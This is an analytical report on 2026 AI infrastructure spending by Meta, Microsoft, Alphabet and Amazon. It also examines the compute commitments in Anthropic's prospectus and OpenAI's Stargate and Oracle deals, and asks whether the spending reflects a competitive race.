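The October reports are a better test of imitation because Meta reported at least a week before the others. On 21 October it raised the bottom of its forecast range by $5 billion. A week later Alphabet left its forecast unchanged and Microsoft lowered its own, and the next day Amazon also made no change. This is only weak evidence against imitation, because Meta's change was small and the year had barely two months left. A company that wanted to respond would more likely do so in its 2027 budget, and Alphabet and Amazon both expect to spend considerably more that year.

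Even a careful statistical estimate of how one company's capex responds to another's would be uncertain, because there are only eleven quarters of data for each of the four companies since the start of 2024, and the same shortages affected all of them.

### What cloud growth can explain

The companies say they are spending because they cannot supply all the computing power customers want. Sales at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew 39% in the third quarter to $46.0 billion. Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion, and Google Cloud grew 103% to $30.7 billion. All three grew faster than in the first quarter, when AWS grew 28%, Azure 40% and Google Cloud 63%. Google's figure includes sales of TPU hardware as well as rented computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

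Jassy told investors in the summer that Amazon would not be able to meet all of this year's demand even with $220 billion of capex. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Executives whose investors worry about overspending have an obvious reason to say this. The sales are better evidence of demand because customers paid, and the cloud businesses are making money on them. Google Cloud's operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, and AWS's rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion.

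Those profits do not yet include most of the cost of the new equipment. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers over about six years, so $6 billion of servers would reduce its profit by about $1 billion a year, though it pays the cash much sooner. A company can therefore report rising cloud profits and negative free cash flow in the same quarter. For the same reason, today's profits can't show whether the 2026 spending will pay for itself.

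Cloud growth also results partly from earlier capex, because a provider with a queue of customers can increase its sales only as fast as it opens data centres. Microsoft added 31 data centres between April and June and 24 between July and September, according to Martin. Azure's 48% growth therefore shows that Microsoft found buyers for its new capacity, but not how many more customers were waiting.

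The larger problem with the demand explanation is that some of the customers are AI labs. If OpenAI rents servers to overtake Anthropic, its cloud provider records the rent as ordinary customer demand. The provider may not be racing, but its capital spending would still depend on a race between its customers. Amazon's list of new AWS agreements in the third quarter includes both OpenAI and Meta.

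Some evidence suggests that demand extends beyond the labs. Hood said in July that the latest quarterly growth in Microsoft's backlog of contracts, which Quartz (2026) put at $678 billion in total, came from companies other than frontier labs. But this describes only that quarter's growth, not the whole backlog.

### Meta, which has few cloud customers

Meta's capex equalled 54% of its revenue in the third quarter, compared with 49% at Microsoft, 40% at Alphabet and 38% at Amazon, whose revenue includes a huge retail business. Meta had the highest percentage even though almost all its revenue comes from advertising and it had no cloud business on the scale of the other three.

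Between the start of the year and October, the midpoint of Meta's forecast range rose 12%, from $125 billion to $140 billion. Alphabet's midpoint rose 11% and Amazon's forecast rose 10%. If growing cloud demand were the main reason for these increases, Meta should have raised its forecast by less than the others. A cause that affected all three companies seems more likely. Higher memory chip prices would produce this pattern, and so would companies keeping pace with one another.

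Meta does have demand of its own. According to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, said AI investments were already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue through better recommendations and more engaged users. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. That growth is consistent with Li's claim, but it could also have causes unrelated to AI.

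Li described the spending on Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier AI division, as a way to open up new sources of revenue, so demand from existing customers can't explain that part of the budget. In April, an analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, what signs would show that the company was heading for a healthy return. He said he was watching whether it was on track to build "leading models and leading products". A model can only be leading relative to someone else's, so rivals clearly matter to his plans. But a company might also want the best model because it expects to sell more with it.

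This makes Meta the strongest case among the four companies for spending ahead of demand, which is not quite the same as racing. Meta is also an imperfect comparison for the other three, because it competes with them to build frontier models.

### Microsoft's shrinking forecast

Microsoft's capital spending forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion in April to $170 billion in October, but by the company's own explanations, it had not cancelled anything. The lower forecast therefore does not necessarily mean that Microsoft had pulled back from a race.

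An accounting change in July removed the first $15 billion from Microsoft's capex figure. Microsoft decided to assume that its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. Roughly speaking, accountants treat a lease as a purchase, called a finance lease, if it covers most of the property's useful life. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of the life of one expected to last 25. Many of Microsoft's future data-centre leases will therefore count as operating leases, or ordinary renting. Microsoft includes finance leases in capex but not operating leases, as techstock01 (2026) explains in *Microsoft*, quoting the company. Microsoft said that its investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged, so it would occupy the same buildings but report less capex for them.

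The other $5 billion reduction came in October. Microsoft had expected to spend more than $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because outside companies were late in delivering computing capacity. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that the delays affected "GPU-as-a-Service" contracts, in which another company provides the chips and Microsoft pays to use them. Such delays can reduce capex if Microsoft treats the contracts as finance leases and records them when the capacity arrives. If a $5 billion contract due to start in September 2026 starts in February 2027 instead, capex for 2026 falls by $5 billion and capex for 2027 rises by the same amount, even though Microsoft's demand for computing capacity has not changed.

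Hood expects spending to speed up in the first half of 2027 as the late capacity arrives. Microsoft also forecast that Azure would grow by 49–50% in the fourth quarter, which doesn't suggest that it needs fewer chips. Other evidence is less clear. New commercial contracts fell 12% from a year earlier and the backlog stopped growing, according to Freedom Bunker. In November, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relayed reports from Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. If Microsoft drops some of the late contracts, part of the delayed spending will be cancelled.

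Microsoft's $5 billion setback shows little about how its rivals would react to one. Alphabet announced its results on the same day as Microsoft, and Amazon a day later, so they had little time to respond. The setback was also small, at about 3% of Microsoft's annual capex.

### What capex leaves out

None of the four companies' capex figures measures AI spending alone. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites, and Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter capex to AWS, which sells ordinary storage and computing as well as AI. Amazon says the past year's increase in its purchases mainly reflects AI, but gives no dollar amount.

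The companies do break down some of their spending by type of equipment. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, and the rest on data centres. At Microsoft, roughly two-thirds of capex between April and June went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* (2026). These percentages help in estimating how soon the equipment will need replacing, but they don't show what it is used for.

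The accounts don't separate spending on training from spending on serving customers. The same chips can often do both, and a company can move them from one to the other after buying them. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, spoke in April of "unprecedented internal and external demand" for AI computing. External demand comes from cloud customers. Internal demand could come from AI answers in Google Search, which serve the public, or from training the next Gemini model, which is closer to what people mean by a race.

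Capex also misses much of the capacity that companies rent, as Microsoft's accounting change shows. At the end of June, Microsoft had signed leases worth $329.1 billion that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not begun. Alphabet's total, about $1.08 trillion, is more than five times its capex forecast for 2026. These sums cover many years and include energy and inventory, so they are not a forecast of AI spending either.

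Meta's data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas show that capex can greatly understate the capacity a company will use. The two projects are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta owns 20% of them, has committed to invest that share (about $8.2 billion), and will pay rent once its leases start in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even the 20% will appear in Meta's capex.

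## Who depends on whom in the disclosed cloud contracts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds a tenant's side to capital spending figures, which cover the companies that own data centres. The prospectus and its amendments set out what the frontier lab owes its suppliers, when the money is due and how either side can end the contracts. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, amended it on 2 and 10 November, and listed its shares on 19 November.

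### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The table compares two lists of Anthropic's contracts, in billions of dollars. The first comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, as CNA reported. Tom's Hardware compiled the second from the October filing. Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds. A "serious breach" is one that the supplier fails to fix.

| Supplier | September draft | October filing | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
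|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPUs) | 161.2 | 161.2 | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach |
| SpaceX | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | November 2026 to May 2033 | Serious breach or undelivered capacity |
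| Nscale | not listed | up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | Serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | not listed | 41.3 | Into 2034 | Serious breach or missed deadlines |
| AMD | over 20 | over 20 | From 2027 | Serious breach |
| Future TPUs from Google and others | not listed | 125–150 (estimate) | Delivered 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| Total | about 518 | about 782–807 | | |

The second total is up to $289 billion larger than the first. But Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whose firm contracts made up 80% of the September total, account for only $17 billion of the increase. Most of the rest comes from new contracts with the two neoclouds, a bigger deal with SpaceX and an estimate for chips that will arrive from 2028. These four suppliers' share therefore falls to about 55%, even though Anthropic owes them slightly more.

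The neocloud contracts divide the risk differently. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the building in time. The suppliers therefore bear much of the risk of late construction, while Anthropic bears the risk of weak demand once the machines are running.

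### Why the totals range from $518 billion to $901 billion

Fortune published two more totals on the day of the October filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range of $542–567 billion, which combines $417 billion in supplier agreements with the $125–150 billion estimate for future TPUs. Forlini probably misread the date of the $417 billion as 31 December 2025, since Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable commitments at the end of 2025 and passed $417 billion in early 2026. The $417 billion probably excludes SpaceX, because its first deal with Anthropic dates from May.

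Fortune's other total comes from *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. The table's October figures for Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda add up to almost exactly that. With chip leases, Kahn's total rises to as much as $750 billion. Adding $125.2 billion of rent under Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to lease capacity outside the big clouds, and $150 billion for future TPUs to the $475 billion would also give about $750 billion. If Kahn calculated it that way, his total leaves out at least part of the Broadcom leases.

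MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion equals the top of Tom's Hardware's range, so it probably includes the full SpaceX contract, even though Anthropic can cancel most of it, and the highest estimate for future TPUs.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic filled in the total it had left blank, $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases. The 10 November amendment raised this to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

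Even this total leaves out the future TPUs and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts the payments left out for this reason at $150–175 billion. Including them would bring the total above $1 trillion, but part of it would be a forecast.

The November total also includes a large amount that the press lists omit. The contracts in the table add up to about $644 billion, excluding the two open-priced deals and using the $121.3 billion that Anthropic gave in November as Google's minimum. That leaves roughly $250 billion of the $895.4 billion total unaccounted for. Anthropic Direct may account for $125.2 billion of this, but the Direct and Broadcom figures are both for five-year leases before interest, so they may partly cover the same machines.

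The rest most likely includes long leases on buildings. About $449 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045, but no contract in the table with a stated end date runs past April 2036, so Anthropic must have signed some much longer agreements. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts on a Kentucky campus, which appears in the accounts of the landlord, TeraWulf. A lab that rents buildings for 20 years and chips for five has the same problem as CoreWeave, whose property leases outlast its customer contracts.

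The prospectus is less useful for measuring how much compute Anthropic will control. Tom's Hardware found no breakdown by chip type and no capacity in gigawatts in the October filing, although an earlier draft mentioned 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity. Estimating Anthropic's share of the world's compute would require guessing what each supplier charges per chip.

### When the bills arrive

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, so these commitments alone are slightly larger than its current annualized sales. It can afford this for a while. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,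 but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, so its bills would grow to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. The company would need far higher revenue, or more money from investors, to pay them.

At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments but only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Kahn reports that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to pass some of the risk on to customers by offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

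Reserving too little compute has also been expensive for Anthropic. It usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more in the third quarter than it had booked. It used $5.0 billion of compute on short-term terms, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. According to Rijo, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

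This gives a lab a reason to reserve more compute than it expects to need, even if it has no rivals. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 when booked a year ahead and $2 at short notice. A lab that books one unit too many wastes $1, while a lab that books one too few pays $1 extra, or turns away a customer who might have paid $5.

### Research and customers compete for the same chips

Paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute appears to have fallen. Tom's Hardware estimates it was at most 44% in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, at most $640 million went on free access to Claude, and at least $5.9 billion, or two-thirds, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing in the same six months, but that is more than the whole compute bill,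 so it is probably the full research budget, including salaries.

Anthropic had more demand than it could supply, and in the half-year it earned $16.3 billion from $2.4 billion of compute for paying customers, or nearly $7 for each dollar. If serving more customers would have earned anything close to that, the company gave up a lot of immediate revenue by keeping two-thirds of its compute for other purposes. The extra customers might have paid less than the average, and Anthropic may not have been able to interrupt a training run to serve them. Even so, a company that wanted only to maximise this year's profit would probably have split its compute differently.

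The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that competition is part of the reason Anthropic favours research, though a company with no rivals might favour it too. He reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. That would fit the definition of a race used here, but it is his summary, and lawyers have good reason to list competitive threats in a prospectus.

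### Suppliers that are also shareholders, resellers and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors and competitors. They also sell access to Claude to their own cloud customers and use Claude themselves.

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023. It has invested about $18 billion, has conditionally promised up to $15 billion more and holds roughly 9% of the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's holding at about $74 billion on paper, based on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. At the November offer price, Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion.

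In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity from Microsoft, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. At the same time, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion.

Anthropic also relies on the three clouds for much of its access to customers. They handled 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Reuters estimated that the fee was about 16 cents per dollar of sales in 2025, and it may have risen since. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's payments to all sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, and its sales through the clouds were about $7.8 billion. If the whole increase went to the three clouds, they kept about 35 cents per dollar.

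The clouds also depend on Anthropic, which owes them at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calls this a floor under their order backlogs, although they receive the money only as they deliver. But Anthropic depends on the clouds more. It could not run Claude at its present scale without them, whereas losing Anthropic would hurt all three but not stop them from operating. Spread evenly over each contract, the minimum payments are about $17 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $7 billion for Microsoft. At their third-quarter pace of sales, that is about 14% of Google Cloud's revenue, 6% of AWS's and 5% of Azure's.

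These averages understate what the cloud companies have at stake. If Anthropic got into serious trouble, Amazon could lose rent, fees on Claude sales and much of a holding worth over $100 billion at once. Amazon therefore has a financial reason to keep Anthropic supplied, even while it develops a competing model. It would get about 9% of what Anthropic's shareholders earn.

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it. They can see its prices and commercial terms, and they could promote their own models ahead of Claude. The suppliers may already be putting their own compute needs first. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) summarises an October draft, seen by the Wall Street Journal, which says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft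 increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs.

If that is accurate, it is the most direct evidence in these contracts that owners of compute can hold back a lab. But a general shortage could also explain it, because Amazon and Microsoft have said they can't supply everyone who wants capacity. To tell whether the cause was rivalry or shortage, one would need to know whether the clouds served other large customers first. If a bank or a drug company got the chips Anthropic had asked for, at the same price, rivalry would be the more likely explanation.

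### Spreading the dependence around

Anthropic limits its dependence on any one supplier partly by using four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software assigns jobs to the different chips. This makes it easier to leave a supplier that raises its prices. Anthropic says the system took years of investment to build.

Counting suppliers overstates how varied Anthropic's hardware is. Google designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. The Broadcom leases and Google's own contract make up about 44% of the $644 billion owed to named suppliers, and the future TPUs would add to that. Leasing the machines gives Anthropic some protection, because Google can't take them back to train its own Gemini models. But Google will also design the next generation of TPUs, which Anthropic will want.

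Another remedy is Anthropic Direct, which Anthropic expects to account for a growing share of its compute investment and to save money in the long term. UA.News reports that the plan also exposes the company to problems a cloud provider would normally handle, including late power connections, permit disputes and equipment shortages.

In a $63 billion deal announced in October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will make up the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount still owed. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $10 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $4 billion,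 Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion.

Under a separate agreement from March, Anthropic can cover some of its quarterly lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at a 15% discount to the market price. Broadcom is a safer partner than Google in one respect, since it has no frontier model. But if Anthropic struggled, Broadcom would be its chip supplier, its creditor and possibly a much larger shareholder.

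Google and AMD also tie part of their funding to leases or to the installation of their equipment. Selling shares to the public could reduce this dependence, and Anthropic says that money from its listing could give it more freedom to choose what it buys. But about a quarter of the $107.3 billion it raised in November came from a private sale of shares to six companies that earn money when AI labs buy more compute: AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

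### Renting from a rival lab

SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is directly relevant to racing because SpaceX also develops the Grok models through xAI. Anthropic's rent began at $1.25 billion a month. At the full rate, which Anthropic expects to reach in December 2026, it would pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter. By comparison, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute from all its suppliers in the second quarter.

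PitchBook (2026) estimated that if SpaceX used its own right to end the deal, an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. That estimate probably predates the larger deal, and it assumes that Anthropic could find the chips elsewhere. Anthropic accepted these terms from a competitor, which suggests that it had few alternatives. It may have needed the capacity for waiting customers or for its own research.

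SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, although a lab racing to build the best model should want to keep its chips. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus, "We have sufficient capacity to provide compute for our own AI models", as quoted in WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. It described using its data centres for both its own AI and paying tenants as a "dual monetization strategy", and Musk said he was talking to other possible tenants.

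SpaceX had an obvious reason to reassure investors that it was not depriving its own lab of computing capacity. But it then enlarged the deal, so it evidently preferred more rent to keeping the extra capacity for Grok. A shortage of staff or ideas at xAI, or a need for cash, might explain that choice. SpaceX's total spending on chips is a poor measure of how hard xAI is competing, because a rival is using a large share of those chips.

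The deal is weaker evidence against a race than it first appears, because once the initial periods end, SpaceX could give notice and have the machines back within about three months if xAI found a better use for them. A ten-year contract with no exit would have been a much clearer sign that SpaceX did not expect to need the capacity for Grok. If SpaceX gave notice in 2027 and moved the chips to its own training, the deal would look like a temporary use of spare capacity by a company that was still racing.

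Amazon and Google also rent compute to Anthropic, which competes with them, but they own large stakes in it and earn fees from selling Claude. They can therefore profit when Anthropic takes customers from their own models. They may be willing to supply Anthropic because of this unusual arrangement, and might treat a competitor differently if they owned no stake in it.

### What regulators found

Anthropic's suppliers have little formal power over it. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold mainly Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. The seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, elects four of the seven directors. Regulators in the United States and Britain have looked at whether cloud companies can influence AI labs by other means.

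The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the companies to provide information, so its staff saw more of the early contracts than the public could. The staff's January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received significant equity and some rights to a share of revenue. They also received consultation rights, some forms of control and some exclusivity, though the extent varied between deals.

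The labs also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab that must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers, the cloud company gets $4 billion of shares and $3 billion of sales for a net outlay of $1 billion plus the cost of running the servers. A competing cloud provider would have to offer the lab a much better price to win that $3 billion of business.

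The FTC staff thought such partnerships could make it harder for other AI companies to get compute and engineers, and harder for the labs to change suppliers. They also noted that cloud companies could obtain sensitive technical and business information. The report was a study and did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law. Anthropic raised much the same concern about information in its warnings to investors nearly two years later.

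The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered only whether each partnership counted as a merger that it could review. Under British law, material influence is the ability to sway a company's policy, and de facto control is the ability to determine it in practice. The CMA can act when a company gains material influence or moves to a higher level of control, if the business involved is large enough in Britain.

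None of the three partnerships met the test. In September 2024, the CMA found that Anthropic's British business was too small for it to review Amazon's investment, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence. In November 2024, it concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. The CMA added that this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

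The companies were much smaller when these decisions were made. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would probably no longer be too small for the CMA to review a new Amazon investment in it. Anthropic tells investors that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

The British test also leaves out some of the power that suppliers have. It covers material influence over a lab's decisions, but a supplier that controls scarce compute can limit what a lab is able to do even if it has no say in those decisions. SpaceX could end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice without holding a share or a board seat, and merger law would treat it like any other supplier ending a contract.

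## OpenAI's announced commitments compared with what followed

OpenAI has announced even larger deals than Anthropic but published far less about their terms. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), so the filing gives the public no list of contracts. Outsiders can still compare each announcement with what happened afterwards.

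AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI compute contracts at face value, including "up to" amounts. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. About $138 billion is with Amazon, which has $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together, $110 billion of it from Anthropic. AIStockWire marks none of OpenAI's contracts as non-cancellable, but the companies have not disclosed the exit terms of most of them, so OpenAI may not be able to cancel them.

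| Deal | Sum announced | How binding | Built or paid | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | Stated intention | One Texas campus nearly complete in November 2026 | Delay at a New Mexico site |
| Oracle, reported September 2025 | About $300 billion over some five years from 2027 | Signed contract, exit terms undisclosed | Less than about $6.7 billion of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026 | Still about $300 billion in November 2026 |
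| Microsoft, October 2025 | $250 billion | Signed commitment, exit terms undisclosed | Undisclosed | Still $250 billion in November 2026 |
| Amazon, November 2025 | $38 billion | Signed contract, exit terms undisclosed | Undisclosed | About $138 billion after an expansion in February 2026 |
| Nvidia, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI, at least 10 gigawatts of systems | Letter of intent | $30 billion invested | Nvidia's chief executive all but ruled out the full sum |
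| AMD, October 2025 | 6 gigawatts of chips, no price published | Signed agreement, with AMD shares as a reward for buying | First gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 | Not known |
| Broadcom, October 2025 | 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, no price published | Term sheet | First systems due in the second half of 2026 | Not known |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some spending twice. Oracle's data centres for OpenAI are Stargate sites, and Oracle is filling them with Nvidia's systems. The payments also run in different directions. Nvidia's $100 billion would have gone to OpenAI, while the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon sums are payments by OpenAI. AIStockWire's total probably leaves out most of the AMD and Broadcom deals. Subtracting the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon sums leaves only about $42 billion, which is far too little for the 16 gigawatts of chips in those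 two deals.

### Stargate

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion in American data centres over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were to be OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners were still finalising their agreements, so the $500 billion was a plan not yet fully backed by contracts.

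Twenty-two months later, Oracle described the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, as nearly complete (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). OpenAI had already trained its Astra model there. A second gigawatt-scale Texas campus, Shackelford, had all its permits, and Oracle expected the handover of the first Nvidia racks within weeks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later spoke of $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a one-gigawatt campus would cost about a tenth of Stargate's $500 billion total, though nearly half of the four years have passed. This rough estimate leaves out money already spent on unfinished sites. Spending on a building programme also tends to rise as more sites start, so a slow first half doesn't mean the plan has failed.

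The companies paying for the construction also differ somewhat from those in the announcement. Oracle calls Abilene "our" campus and has raised tens of billions of dollars to build for OpenAI and other customers. OpenAI had no debt and only $46 million of capital expenditure in a quarter, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's own investment is far smaller than the $500 billion announced, although it will have to pay rent on what its partners build.

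### The Oracle contract

Oracle disclosed the size of its AI contracts before anyone publicly linked the amounts to OpenAI. In June 2025 it told the US securities regulator that it expected one cloud agreement to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which starts in June 2027. In September Oracle reported remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet recognized) of $455 billion, up 359% in a year. Press reports then attributed about $300 billion of this to OpenAI, for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity over roughly five years.

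Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up* found the $300 billion figure in neither Oracle's filings nor the two companies' own statements. Oracle doesn't break down its RPO by customer, and accounting rules don't require it to. Cape Fear Advisors considers the link to OpenAI reasonable but notes that the amount is an outside estimate. The estimate also doesn't closely match the "more than $30 billion" Oracle disclosed in June, since $300 billion over five years is $60 billion a year. Oracle may have enlarged the contract over the summer, or the June figure may have described only the contract's first year.

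Oracle (2026) reported that its remaining performance obligations (RPO) had reached $664 billion by the end of August 2026. If OpenAI still owed about $300 billion, its share had fallen from 66% to 45% in a year, entirely because other business had grown from $155 billion to $364 billion.

Oracle had recorded very little of the OpenAI contract as revenue by then. Its annual report states that no customer provided 10% or more of its $67.4 billion revenue in the year to May 2026, so OpenAI provided less than about $6.7 billion, or 2% of the reported contract. That disclosure was accurate but covered only past revenue, so it did not show that OpenAI accounted for nearly half of Oracle's contracted future revenue.

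### How Oracle is paying for it

Oracle has to build computing capacity before it can rent it out. Its capital expenditure rose from $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, well above the $32.0 billion its operations brought in. Its borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion. It also had to pay lenders more, with the interest rate on its 30-year notes rising from 5.95% in September 2025 to 6.70% on similar notes five months later.

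By June 2026, Oracle's large AI contracts included $75 billion of hardware that customers had paid for in advance or supplied themselves, according to Oracle (2026). If a customer brings its own chips, Oracle needs to finance only the rest of the site, and it loses less if the customer leaves. Contracts of this kind accounted for most of the growth in Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO) in the first five months of 2026. Oracle doesn't say whether its contract with OpenAI is one of them.

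Oracle raised the amount it had forecast but issued new debt earlier than it had expected. In June it expected to raise about $40 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027, including $20 billion from selling shares, and to issue no more debt in calendar 2026. It had sold the $20 billion of shares by September. In November it raised another $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt at 7% to 8.5%, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

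On 20 November, Oracle posted that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract, including vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to the buyer or let it pay later. It added that any reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Dina notes that Oracle did not say which reports it meant.

Even if Oracle is right, its funding covers only its own obligations under the contract. OpenAI expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026, and the contract averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI therefore needs either much higher sales or much more money from investors to pay this one supplier. Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029. It would probably miss those targets if OpenAI paid late or used less capacity than it had reserved.

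### How much Oracle has delivered

Oracle has shown that it can build quickly. It delivered 850 megawatts of new capacity between June and August 2026, along with more than 300,000 GPUs, almost three times what it had delivered in the previous quarter. At that pace, it could supply 4.5 gigawatts in about 16 months if all the new capacity went to OpenAI, but Oracle has other customers.

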